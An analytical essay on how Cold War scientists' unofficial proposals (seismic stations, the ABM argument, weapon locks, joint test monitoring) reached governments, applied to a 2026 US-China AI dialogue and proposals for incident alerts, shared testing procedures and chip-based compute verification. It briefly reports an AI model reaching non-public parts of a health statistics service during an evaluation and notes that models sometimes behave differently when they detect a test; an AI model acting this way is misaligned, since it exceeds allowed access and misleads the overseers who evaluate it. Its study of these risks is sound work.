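The six scientists could explain all this without revealing secrets, because seismology was an open science and they did not have to describe a bomb. But they had no authority to say how many stations or inspections their governments would accept.

The Soviet government took up the idea within three months. In a letter to Kennedy on 19 December 1962, Khrushchev offered three automatic stations on Soviet territory and said foreigners could help transport the equipment, with precautions against spying. He also accepted two or three on-site inspections a year. The Cuban missile crisis had ended less than eight weeks earlier, and both leaders were looking for something to agree on.

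American officials saw the boxes as a supplement to inspections. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, the United States gradually reduced its demand from 10–12 inspections a year to seven, but the Soviet Union would not go above three. Khrushchev seems to have believed that three would be enough. He wrote that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had mentioned two to four inspections to a Soviet diplomat, but Kennedy replied that Dean's figure had been eight to ten. Access to leaders helps scientists deliver proposals, but it also makes their casual remarks riskier. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had reportedly suggested to a Soviet geophysicist that an offer of three or four might open the way to a compromise. If so, Soviet leaders may have taken his remark as something like an official offer.

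In July 1963 Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, according to ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so it needed neither black boxes nor inspectors, and both superpowers went on testing underground. The Pugwash proposal had reached two heads of government and changed the Soviet position, but nobody built the stations. American, British and Soviet negotiators returned to the idea of tamper-resistant stations on Soviet soil in the test ban talks of 1977 to 1980, but those talks ended without a treaty.

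### The case against missile defence

The second proposal was that both countries give up anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which sounded harmless because they shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. In the early 1960s, most Soviet officials saw no reason to limit a weapon that protected their own cities.

American scientists objected to missile defences for two reasons. Defences would speed up the arms race, because a country facing one could build more warheads to overwhelm it. They could also make it more tempting to attack first in a crisis. Suppose each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles and a defence that can stop 200. If one side waits to be attacked, 800 missiles get through. If it strikes first and destroys 800 of the enemy's missiles on the ground, the enemy has only 200 left to fire back, and the defence can stop them all. A defence that is nearly useless against a full attack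 could therefore look quite valuable to a side that strikes first.

In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study that draws mainly on Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, Rani finds no sign that Pugwash produced this argument. The Americans had worked it out at home and used the meetings to persuade Soviet colleagues. In *Arms Control Physics* (1989), the physicist Frank von Hippel writes that the Americans proposed a treaty limiting ABMs as early as 1964. At the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, that January, the Soviet scientist Mikhail Millionshchikov was deeply sceptical. Two Americans who met him there and again later that year thought that smaller, informal meetings in between had made him more sympathetic.

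*Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig 1996) argues that Pugwash introduced American and Soviet scientists to each other but was too large and loosely organized for detailed work. Paul Doty's Soviet-American study group gave the same people time to argue. Scientists first suggested such a group at the Moscow Pugwash conference in 1960.

### Three days in Moscow

The study group's meeting of December 1967 followed an October invitation from Millionshchikov. He had asked a small group of Americans to Moscow to discuss arms control and "the ABM race in particular", according to an intelligence report in the National Security Archive's *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967). American officials could not tell whether the invitation showed Soviet interest or was a "fishing expedition".

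The Americans went as private individuals, but officials briefed them carefully on 5 December. The National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) record which Soviet weapons the officials wanted to hear about. The officials also advised the scientists on what they could "properly say" about MIRVs, missiles carrying several warheads that can each hit a different target. If the Soviets raised MIRVs, the scientists could present them as a response to Soviet defences. Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, told the scientists to press for formal talks between governments, to avoid a formal link with the American embassy, and to stop using the word "freeze", which had picked up bad associations. On 7 December, Doty (1967) sent Millionshchikov a statement of the group's concerns and a list of questions, in a letter put together in a hurry because a colleague was leaving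 that night to see him.

Several Soviet officials sat at the back of the Moscow conference and said nothing. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists a deputy defence minister and a KGB colonel on the Soviet side. Arguments made there could therefore reach the Soviet military and security services directly.

The National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967), the American record of the meeting, shows both sides revising their positions. Doty told the Soviets that his group's views were close to the administration's, but that its members would speak for themselves and point out where they differed. Jack Ruina, who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, explained that the limited defence the United States was planning could stop a small attack from China but not a Soviet one. The radio scientist Aleksandr Shchukin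 asked whether defences had led the Americans to develop MIRVs. George Rathjens, an American arms control expert, said they had, and that the United States might be overreacting. His answer gave the Soviets a concrete example of the arms race the Americans had been warning about and stayed within what officials had approved.

The Soviet historian Vladimir Khvostov was pleased to hear the Americans discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, which he said they had not done at Udaipur. Soviet negotiators had long insisted on linking the two. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa asked why mobile land-based missiles were a problem when Americans had praised their own submarine missiles for being hard to destroy. Rathjens replied that submarines were large and could be counted during construction, which mattered because each side would have to check the other's forces from outside. Wiesner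 thought limiting the number of launchers was the only workable basis for an agreement, but wanted to leave the exact figures to the governments.

The scientists could agree on why defences were dangerous and what kind of limit might work, but they could not negotiate a figure. The Soviets also warned that an agreement would be hard to reach while the war in Vietnam continued.

Official arms talks began in November 1969. The former Soviet negotiator Nazarkin (2024) recounts that the two governments took until May 1971 to agree to concentrate on a permanent treaty on missile defence, along with some limits on offensive weapons. The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field. The two countries cut this to one site each in 1974, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

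### Would the governments have agreed anyway?

Kubbig credits Pugwash and the study group with a major part in changing the Soviet leadership's mind about ABMs. Von Hippel names Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, as the scientists who helped to persuade their government. Evangelista makes the fullest case, which rests on the fact that the scientists knew the leaders, who adopted the argument during the years when the scientists were making it. But as Rani points out, almost no direct evidence survives of a scientist taking the argument to a leader.

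There are other explanations. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who answered that defensive weapons saved lives. Nazarkin draws on the memoirs of the Soviet ambassador in Washington, and Soviet diplomats later recalled that the American officials' arguments eventually had an effect. The Nixon administration also had its own reasons to want the treaty, chiefly to check the Soviet nuclear threat, according to the National Security Archive. If Soviet leaders had already concluded that their defences did not work, they gave up little by limiting them.

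Rani thinks two accounts are about equally likely. In one, Soviet technical advisers had given up on missile defence and Soviet leaders wanted an arms control success, so the leaders would have signed without the scientists. In the other, which is Evangelista's view, many officials still hoped that defences would work, and the scientists' argument was crucial.

Kosygin's answer at Glassboro in June 1967 showed that American officials had failed to persuade him, which left a role for Soviet scientists. But Millionshchikov had been changing his mind since 1964, and he had evidently not persuaded Kosygin either. The evidence that the meetings changed scientists' minds is therefore much stronger than the evidence that those scientists changed the policy. Most plausibly, the scientists made the treaty easier and perhaps quicker to reach, because Soviet leaders had advisers of their own who could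 explain the American position.

### Locks for a rival's weapons

Washington wanted the Soviet Union to have permissive action links, because a lock on a Soviet weapon would protect Americans too.

*Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), by Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, describes the American side. In late 1960 members of Congress and the physicist Harold Agnew visited NATO bases in Europe. In Germany they saw aircraft with German markings and American nuclear bombs, guarded by a single American soldier with a rifle. Sandia built a prototype lock for nuclear weapons, and in June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for the American ones assigned to NATO.

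That December, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks at a public arms control symposium in Michigan. He was a senior official giving a prepared speech, so the disclosure was clearly authorized. The main idea was no longer secret, though historians know less about what Americans told Soviet scientists in private.

The early locks were simple enough to explain safely. An electromechanical switch kept a circuit open, and the weapon could not be armed until someone entered a four-digit code. Later designs had codes of six or twelve digits, limited the number of wrong attempts, and put the lock deep inside the warhead so that a thief could not wire around it. Explaining these later designs in detail would reveal something about the warhead and perhaps about how to defeat the lock.

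The Soviet Union later fitted coded blocking devices to its own missiles. It is hard to say how much the Americans influenced this decision, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep tight control over the armed forces. But the Americans gave up little through the disclosure, and it may have helped engineers who wanted such a device to argue for one.

The United States did not do the same for China or Pakistan. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that Chinese scientists had asked about the locks in the 1990s, when the two countries' weapons laboratories were working together. The Clinton administration declined to share them because officials worried that the information would reveal too much about American weapons. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration considered offering the locks to Pakistan but decided against it. Its lawyers worried about the Non-Proliferation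 Treaty, which bars the United States from helping countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers to make nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. The United States instead spent nearly $100 million on other security help for Pakistan, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and training.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares such cases in *Keep your enemies safer* and argues that the complexity of the technology makes a large difference. A government can share a simple safety device by describing it, but a complex one requires experts from both countries to work together long enough to build trust and pass on knowledge that isn't written down. This explains the contrast between 1962 and the 1990s quite well, but the cases also differed in other ways. Pakistan's legal status was different from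 the Soviet Union's, and by the end of the 1990s American politicians were accusing China of stealing warhead designs, so it might have been hard to persuade Congress to share even a simple lock in 1999.

Sharing an idea instead of a device also avoided the concern about hidden switches, because a Soviet engineer who built his own lock from an American description used no American parts.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

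The black-box idea returned in a different form in 1986. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had suspended Soviet tests in July 1985 and said that verification would not be an obstacle to a ban. The Reagan administration opposed a ban and argued that the Soviet Union had probably broken a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons.

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, proposed to the Soviet Academy of Sciences that the two organisations jointly monitor both countries' main nuclear test sites. The scientists would put instruments in the ground and find out what problems arose, without waiting for a treaty. Thomas Cochran, the NRDC physicist who negotiated the agreement, recounts this in his lecture *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987).

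- **22 May.** Cochran presented the idea at a workshop in Moscow.
- **28 May.** Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the academy, had obtained the government's approval in principle, and the two organisations signed an agreement.
- **June.** NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and obtained an American export licence in a little over a week.
- **4 July.** The American seismologists arrived in Moscow.
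- **9 July.** They and their Soviet colleagues set up the first station, at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan.

The Soviet leadership formally backed the project on the day the first station opened. The National Security Archive's *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986) reproduces the decision, which followed a memo from the foreign minister, the defence minister, the minister in charge of nuclear weapons production and others. The leadership instructed the foreign ministry to tell Washington that the Soviet government supported the scientists' agreement. The Americans used private money and ordinary seismic equipment, and their government disliked the project but had not forbidden it.

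The export licence may have come quickly partly because of the equipment. According to the scientists' own notice, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, the stations were configured to the standards of a planned civilian network for studying earthquakes worldwide. Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California lent most of the first instruments. The partners later replaced them with better ones costing more than $600,000 and put some of these in boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, where there was less surface noise.

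### Closed stations and restricted visas

By the end of August 1986 the teams had three stations about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site. Pairs of American seismologists took turns running them with Soviet colleagues. Soviet officials accepted this largely because there were no Soviet tests to record. When testing resumed in February 1987, they insisted that the stations shut down around each explosion. A military officer flew in a few days before to seal the instruments, and another official came the day after to let the scientists restart them. The teams had trouble getting back to the stations quickly, so the instruments were off about half the time during the first weeks.

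Cochran argued that the shutdowns did little scientific harm, because the project aimed to show that nobody was testing in secret, and the tests during the shutdowns were announced. The shutdowns also gave NRDC advance notice of Soviet explosions, which the Soviet government had never announced before. A station that the host can switch off would be useless for enforcing a treaty, but the arrangement worked as an experiment because neither government was relying on it.

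The American half of the project had more trouble. In September 1986 NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to help choose sites around the Nevada test site. The Reagan administration delayed their visas until after their planned departure, then barred them from seeing the proposed sites unless they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the administration's preferred way to measure a test. Soviet officials refused because they thought the administration was using the seismologists to promote its own position. The visitors got seven days in the country, so the two teams chose the Nevada sites from a laboratory in California, using slides, rock samples and maps. The administration imposed the same restrictions on three more Soviet seismologists whom NRDC invited for two months in 1987.

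Cochran blamed the administration's hostility to a test ban. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), he said American officials kept the Soviet visitors away from the sites because the visitors did not represent the Soviet government. Either way, the administration made access for unofficial visitors depend on a dispute between governments. The visa conditions did not stop the project, but they left it lopsided, with Americans working for months in Kazakhstan while their Soviet colleagues could barely visit Nevada.

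### What the instruments recorded

The data helped with an argument about whether the Soviet Union had cheated. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the strength of its waves at distant stations. The rock deep beneath the Nevada site weakens these waves more than the rock beneath the Kazakh site, so an explosion in Kazakhstan looks larger than an equal one in Nevada.

Seismic magnitude rises by about 0.8 for each tenfold increase in an explosion's size. If Kazakh rock adds 0.35 to the magnitude and an analyst ignores it, the estimated size will be too high by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.8), or about 2.7, so a legal 100-kiloton test would look like an illegal 270-kiloton test.

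The Kazakh stations could help measure this difference. The American government knew the size of its own explosions in Nevada, and waves lose strength in the same way whether they travel from Nevada to Kazakhstan or back. The scientists could use recordings of Nevada tests made in Kazakhstan to calibrate their estimates of Soviet tests. Cochran said the early results were consistent with Soviet compliance. The results also suggested that high-frequency waves travelled well through the region's rock, which made it more plausible that a network of stations inside the Soviet Union could detect small tests.

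Cochran advocated a test ban and reported these results as preliminary, but the method was open and other seismologists could check it. The partners continued with tests whose size they knew in advance. In September 1987 they set off three large chemical explosions near the Kazakh stations. The following April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada*, they planned explosions of up to 15 tons of TNT in Nevada, with Soviet and American scientists monitoring them from stations around the site.

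### The official experiment of 1988

The American and Soviet governments began formal talks on nuclear testing in November 1987. In January 1988 American officials toured the Soviet test site, and the two governments planned what became the Joint Verification Experiment. Each let the other's experts measure one of its nuclear explosions, in Nevada on 17 August and in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

This was an official test of CORRTEX, the method that Soviet officials had resisted when the Reagan administration tied it to visas. According to the Los Angeles Times' *May Set Precedent on Verification*, CORRTEX uses a cable in a hole about 30 feet from the explosion. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed of the crushing indicates the size of the explosion. The method can be accurate for large explosions, but the visiting team needs to know a good deal about the local rock and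 how the host has set up the test. The Soviets also measured the explosions with seismic instruments, which they considered good enough to check compliance with a treaty.

The experiment helped negotiators finish new verification rules, which the presidents signed in June 1990. The rules let visiting experts measure larger tests on site and use seismic stations inside the testing country. The 150-kiloton limit, which the two governments had agreed to in 1974, came into force that December.

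*The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018) describes unreliable monitoring as both a real source of mistrust and a pretext for delaying a ban. The NRDC project made that pretext harder to use by putting Americans near the Soviet test site two years before the official experiment and showing that Soviet officials could tolerate them. The Los Angeles Times noted in a 1986 editorial, *It's Encouraging*, that Moscow approved the expedition shortly before the governments agreed in principle to discuss verification. But Gorbachev wanted a test ban and better relations regardless of the project, and the official experiment tested the Reagan administration's preferred method at least as much as NRDC's. The private scientists did not get the test ban they wanted, and both countries continued testing after 1988.

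### A proposal that secrecy stopped

Seismologists could monitor a test without seeing the bomb. Verifying that a country had destroyed its warheads was harder, because an inspector has to know that the object entering the dismantling plant is a real warhead. The obvious way is to measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement can reveal what the warhead contains and how its parts are arranged. American law treats that information as secret, and the Soviet Union did too.

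In 1987 the Federation of American Scientists, an arms control group, and scientists from the Soviet academy began a five-year study of deep cuts in nuclear weapons, including ways to verify warhead destruction and a halt to making material for bombs. According to a paper on the Federation's website, almost all American-Soviet discussion of these questions over the previous decade had been unofficial because the American government was hostile to such controls. This is an advocate's account, but no treaty required either side to let the other verify that it had destroyed its warheads.

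In July 1989, scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and the Soviet Academy of Sciences measured radiation from a nuclear warhead on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. The Americans' detector identified the nuclear material through the missile launcher. The test showed that inspectors could confirm a warhead's presence, and also why weapons designers worried about letting them measure it closely. The American navy did not offer one of its own ships for a similar test.

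Late in 1991 scientists from the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories joined the unofficial discussions, which until then had lacked people who understood warheads. In 1994 and 1995 the American and Russian governments negotiated over an agreement that would have let them exchange some classified information about their stockpiles. The talks collapsed, and no later treaty has provided for verified warhead dismantlement. The unofficial scientists had stated the proposal clearly and revised it over several years, but they could not test it properly because the governments did not release the secrets they needed.

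A lack of authority could also block much smaller exchanges. At the 1967 briefing in Washington, Doty's group asked whether it could take the Soviets some results from VELA, an American research programme on detecting underground tests. The data concerned earthquakes near the Kuril Islands, and a recommendation to share it was already under way. Kohler objected to the scientists handing it over and wanted the government to deliver it first. He agreed to try to arrange this before they left, so that they could discuss the data and ask for similar exchanges.

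### The failures belong in the count

The proposals that got furthest had a few things in common. Scientists could explain a black box, a simple lock or the danger of missile defence without giving away a weapon design. Someone with access to the leadership could then take the idea further, though an American official disclosed the locks directly. The governments also had their own reasons to be interested at the time. Kubbig lists similar conditions, emphasising the need to raise an important subject at the right moment, build lasting networks and look for common interests.

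Following such a list does not guarantee success. One reader of Rani's study, a doctoral student working on arms control agreements, warned against choosing cases because they turned out well. Suppose scientists made fifty proposals during the Cold War, forty of them had support from people close to the leaders, and governments adopted four of those forty and none of the others. Someone who studied only the four successes would see that all of them had this support, but would miss the thirty-six proposals that had it and still failed.

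Rani replies that the study was meant to find out the most such meetings can achieve, which matters if a few large successes account for most of their value. That is a fair reason to study Pugwash, but the study does not show how often an ordinary meeting succeeds. Successes also leave better records. Participants write memoirs about a treaty they think they helped bring about, and historians search the archives for its origins. A suggestion that a Soviet delegate took home to an uninterested official in 1965 may survive as one line in a report, or not at all.

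The official talks of 1959 had much in common with the channels that succeeded. The American and Soviet governments sent their own scientific experts to discuss how to detect underground tests, so the talks had technical knowledge, data and government authority. They ended in a dispute over the data, the theories and the instruments, according to Physics Today. Three years later, six scientists at Pugwash, who had far less authority, made a proposal on the same problem that Khrushchev partly accepted.

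## Which AI safety proposals could pass today's controls

AI safety research is harder to separate from sensitive knowledge than seismology was, because a method for understanding or restraining a model may also help someone build a better one. A government will want to know what its rival could do with a proposal before it asks whether sharing the proposal is legal.

### What a rival could do with safety research

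Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways in which joint work on AI safety could backfire:

1. It could make AI systems more capable everywhere, including at dangerous tasks.
2. It could help the rival more than it helps the country that is ahead.
3. It could expose secrets about something other than AI. Researchers who want to estimate how much damage an AI system could do to a country's computer networks, for example, may need to know where those networks are weak.
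4. It could give one partner a chance to sabotage shared systems or misuse shared resources.

They then consider how far each risk applies to four areas of research. They judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure and model evaluation, though they don't advise giving up on the harder two.

Verification, in this sense, means confirming a claim that someone has already made. If a developer says that it trained a model on a certain set of data, a verifier checks that statement and can learn little beyond whether it is true. Finding out what the data were without such a claim is a different and more intrusive task. The Open Skies Treaty applied a similar idea to military flights by letting members fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Some methods don't fit this pattern. For example,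 formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, might reveal properties of a model that its developers hadn't known about.

Protocols are agreed written procedures, such as a common definition of an "AI incident" or standards for protecting model weights. Sharing them is fairly safe because the partners mostly write down what both already know. Chinese companies have some experience with this, since 17 of them signed safety commitments that a government think tank released in 2024. The main danger is political, because governments and companies use standards bodies to promote rules that suit their own products.

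Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A shared computing cluster that can run large safety experiments can also train a dangerous model, and either partner could tamper with it. Software for organising tests is much less sensitive, and Britain's AI Safety Institute has already released its own.

Evaluations vary the most in risk. Testers need special techniques to find the most a model can do, and those techniques can also improve the model in ordinary use. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, is useful in tests but also improves performance on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction in. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure their progress. Tests for bias or false statements carry much less risk.

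These ratings are expert judgements. Bucknall and colleagues deliberately leave out the benefits of cooperation in each area, which is a serious gap for anyone planning a dialogue because the safest topics may also be the least useful to discuss.

### Is it safer to avoid technical subjects?

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation that works closely with the armed forces, takes a more cautious view. It suggests that the safer course is to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss risk management, incident reporting, "red lines" for dangerous abilities and how to run a safety institute.

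The commentary gives three examples of safety techniques with other uses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, so it can promote freedom or Communist Party ideology, depending on who rates them. A test of whether a model can help with hacking could also help someone train a model to hack. Research into the inner workings of models, which scientists do largely to check that they are safe, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs. Such designs would be especially useful to Chinese developers, who are short of advanced chips.

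RAND also warns that safety measures can encourage risk, as better seatbelts and brakes let people drive faster. American officials had this worry about Pakistan, which they thought might keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it had PALs. Whether this is a good reason to withhold a safety method depends on what China would do without it. If the Chinese military would hold back an unreliable system, a method that makes it reliable would lead to earlier use. If Chinese developers would release the system anyway, Americans are better off if the developers have the method. The second case seems more likely for commercial models, which Chinese companies already offer worldwide, and the first is more plausible for weapons.

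RAND's distinction between technical and non-technical subjects is easy for officials to apply but a poor guide to risk. The two governments could, without revealing any secrets, agree on a red line that no model may help an amateur make a dangerous virus. But testing whether a model has crossed that line means writing the questions, knowing the right answers and deciding what score is too high, which is some of the most sensitive work in the field. Choosing at random which computers to inspect is also technical, but any statistics student could explain how to do it.

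The advice also conflicts with RAND's own view, drawn from the PAL case, that cooperation is easier later if experts from the two countries already know each other. Engineers mostly get to know each other by working on engineering. A dialogue limited to risk frameworks would attract policy scholars and lawyers, who are already well represented in the AI dialogues.

The two analyses agree on incident reporting and written protocols. RAND adds that Americans could learn from China about incident reporting, because all three Chinese AI regulations in force at the time required some form of it. The analyses would disagree on verification, since RAND's advice would rule out most of it as technical. But sorting proposals by subject is of limited use, because "verification" covers both a hidden mark in an AI-generated picture and a foreign inspector in a data centre, which carry quite different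 risks.

### What the two governments have set up

The American and Chinese governments held the first session of their new AI dialogue in September 2026, during the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reports that Bessent wanted protocols for the main risks, including AI agents that escape human control and attacks by non-state groups.

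Xi made a state visit to Washington a few days later, and each government published its own account of the agreements. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be "in November 2026". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new name, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence". Both governments said they would also set up a channel for reporting incidents.

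The difference in names could cause trouble if American officials take "super intelligence" to mean only the most advanced systems. Chinese officials might then expect a warning about an incident that the Americans consider outside the agreement.

The agenda is also uncertain. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary listed neither subject. Others in Washington want the dialogue to do less. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US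 and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

It is also unclear when either side should use the incident channel. The American proposal before the summit covered AI incidents that threaten national security, but the White House did not define an incident when it announced the deal. The next day, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody knew what kind of notice each side would give. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical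 failure for an attack.

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor progress on the incident channel. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business publication Caixin on 24 November, still described the next dialogue as set for that month. The governments may have counted the presidents' meeting as the exchange, or officials may have met in Shenzhen without announcing it. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

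A proposal can therefore be sent to officials, but the first to receive it may be trade negotiators, who would need someone else to tell them whether it works.

### Obstacles that all proposals share

Visa rules, Chinese travel approval, the conditions on federal grants and the investment rules apply in much the same way whatever the subject. They are manageable for a proposal that needs only drafts and short meetings, but a serious obstacle for one that needs people to work together for months. Otherwise, a proposal's chances depend mostly on what information it contains and who owns that information. The following judgements on four proposals are based on the rules in force in early December 2026 and are not legal rulings.

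### An incident-notification format

The new channel will need a standard first message. It might give the time of discovery, the type of incident, the countries and systems affected, whether the incident is continuing, whether it seems intentional, what the government has done so far, and whom to call. A blank version of this message contains no controlled technology, so the people drafting it can publish it and debate the wording by email.

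Agreeing on a threshold for alerts would be harder. In June 2026, according to EconoTimes, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed. Washington had no reason to tell Beijing about this if the channel covers only threats to American or Chinese national security. But if it covers any model that leaves a test and enters a real network, Washington should have sent an alert, because the next network could be Chinese.

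Experts could write out twenty such cases, have each side sort them separately, and then discuss any disagreements. They could also hold a drill in which one team sends alerts about invented incidents and the other says how it would respond. Neither exercise requires access to an AI model, so both sides can test this proposal together without any of the usual difficulties.

A completed form is more sensitive than a blank one because the company involved may not want competitors to know what happened, and details of an unfixed security flaw could help attackers. The format should therefore separate a brief first alert, which a government can send within hours, from a technical follow-up that may need the company's consent. This fits the advice of Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, to start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

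Officials may send a warning earlier if the form lets them write "cause unknown" without embarrassment, though no form can make a government report an incident it would rather hide. Officials also have a practical reason to read a draft, because the two governments have announced a channel but published no rules for using it.

### A common procedure for testing models before release

Abiri points out that incident alerts help only after something has gone wrong and argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The governments could start with a common testing procedure.

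Two laboratories can test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult hacking task in 5 per cent of attempts. A laboratory that tries once will probably report that the model can't do it. A laboratory that makes 100 independent attempts has about a 99.4 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^100) of seeing at least one success. A real attacker might well try a hundred times. A common procedure would specify the number of attempts, the tools the model may use, whether testers first remove its safeguards, and how they report borderline results.

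American researchers can send Chinese colleagues a draft that they intend to publish. Techniques for coaxing better results from a model are harder to share, because a company whose techniques work much better will want to keep them secret. The procedure can avoid this problem by requiring each side to use its best techniques and report how much effort it made, without describing the techniques.

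Revisions to a proposed test will still be worse if company engineers don't take part. Models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test. An engineer who has seen this in an unreleased model may know that the proposed test would give falsely reassuring results, but she needs her employer's permission to explain why. University researchers can improve the test without her, but they may leave in a flaw they cannot find.

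The partners can test the procedure on a model with published weights, such as one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Each team runs the test in its own country, then the teams compare scores and investigate any large difference. The Americans don't need any contact with Alibaba. To use an unreleased American model, the partners need its developer's consent, and the Commerce Department could impose a licence requirement, as it did on Anthropic in June 2026.

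Delivery looks promising because Bessent has already named the subject, but the administration has declined to publish its own framework for releasing frontier models. American officials would have to decide how much of that framework to explain to Chinese officials before the two sides could exchange best practices in detail.

### Checking large training runs through chips

Suppose the two governments agreed to tell each other before training any model above a certain size. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a way to check compliance with rules of this kind. In outline, it works as follows:

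1. While a chip is training a model, it occasionally stores a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights at that moment.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the training run, including the data, the settings and saved copies of the weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read the fingerprints.
4. The developer shows which run each fingerprint came from, and the inspectors repeat short stretches of the training to check that the record is genuine.

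Inspectors who select chips at random don't have to examine every one. If a developer uses 1 per cent of its chips for a hidden run and inspectors check 300 chips, their chance of finding at least one from that run is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. This assumes that the inspectors know where all the chips are and that nobody has altered the fingerprints, and neither assumption is safe. Bucknall and colleagues say that such methods are at an early stage and would have to withstand physical tampering.

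A description this general reveals nothing sensitive, and Shavit published a much more detailed one. Problems arise when engineers adapt the method to real chips, because they have to store the fingerprints where the chip's owner can't reach them, which means discussing the chip's security hardware. Manufacturers keep those details secret, and the American control list covers technology for designing advanced chips. Chinese manufacturers also have secrets to protect, and China has its own export rules.

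Using only American chips wouldn't avoid the problem, because a method that works only on those chips would miss a growing share of Chinese computing. AsiaOne reports that Bessent told CNBC China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it can buy under licence, while it tries to build its own supply. Chinese officials also suspect American chips of containing hidden controls. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied there were any. Pakistani officials had a similar fear about American PALs.

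A device outside the chip might avoid some of these difficulties because it could record the traffic between chips without examining their design. It would probably provide less information than a chip that keeps its own records, and inspectors would still have to enter the building to install it.

The partners could test a method like this on a small scale. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the arithmetic commonly used for training, and might reach 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 750 of them would perform about 8 × 10^23 operations in a month, which should be enough to expose many faults in the method. A cluster of that size would be close to the licence threshold in the November rule. But a training run of 10^26 operations would take those chips more than ten years, so a full-scale test would have to happen in a leading company's data centre, where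 neither government is likely to admit the other's engineers.

Officials can read a published design at any time. But the two governments have not agreed on a limit that it could be used to check, and Kratsios's statement suggests that Washington doesn't currently want one. Negotiators might not need the method for years, as happened with the seismic stations that scientists proposed in 1962.

### Exchanging biological-risk test material

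To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, developers ask it questions that an expert could answer but a beginner could not. They may also show it a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong and ask what to change. American and Chinese developers could compare their models more reliably if they used the same questions. But a complete set of good answers would help someone trying to make a weapon.

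The other proposals can pass American export rules through publication, but for this one publication would be the most dangerous option. No responsible company would publish instructions for making a pathogen, even if the law allowed it.

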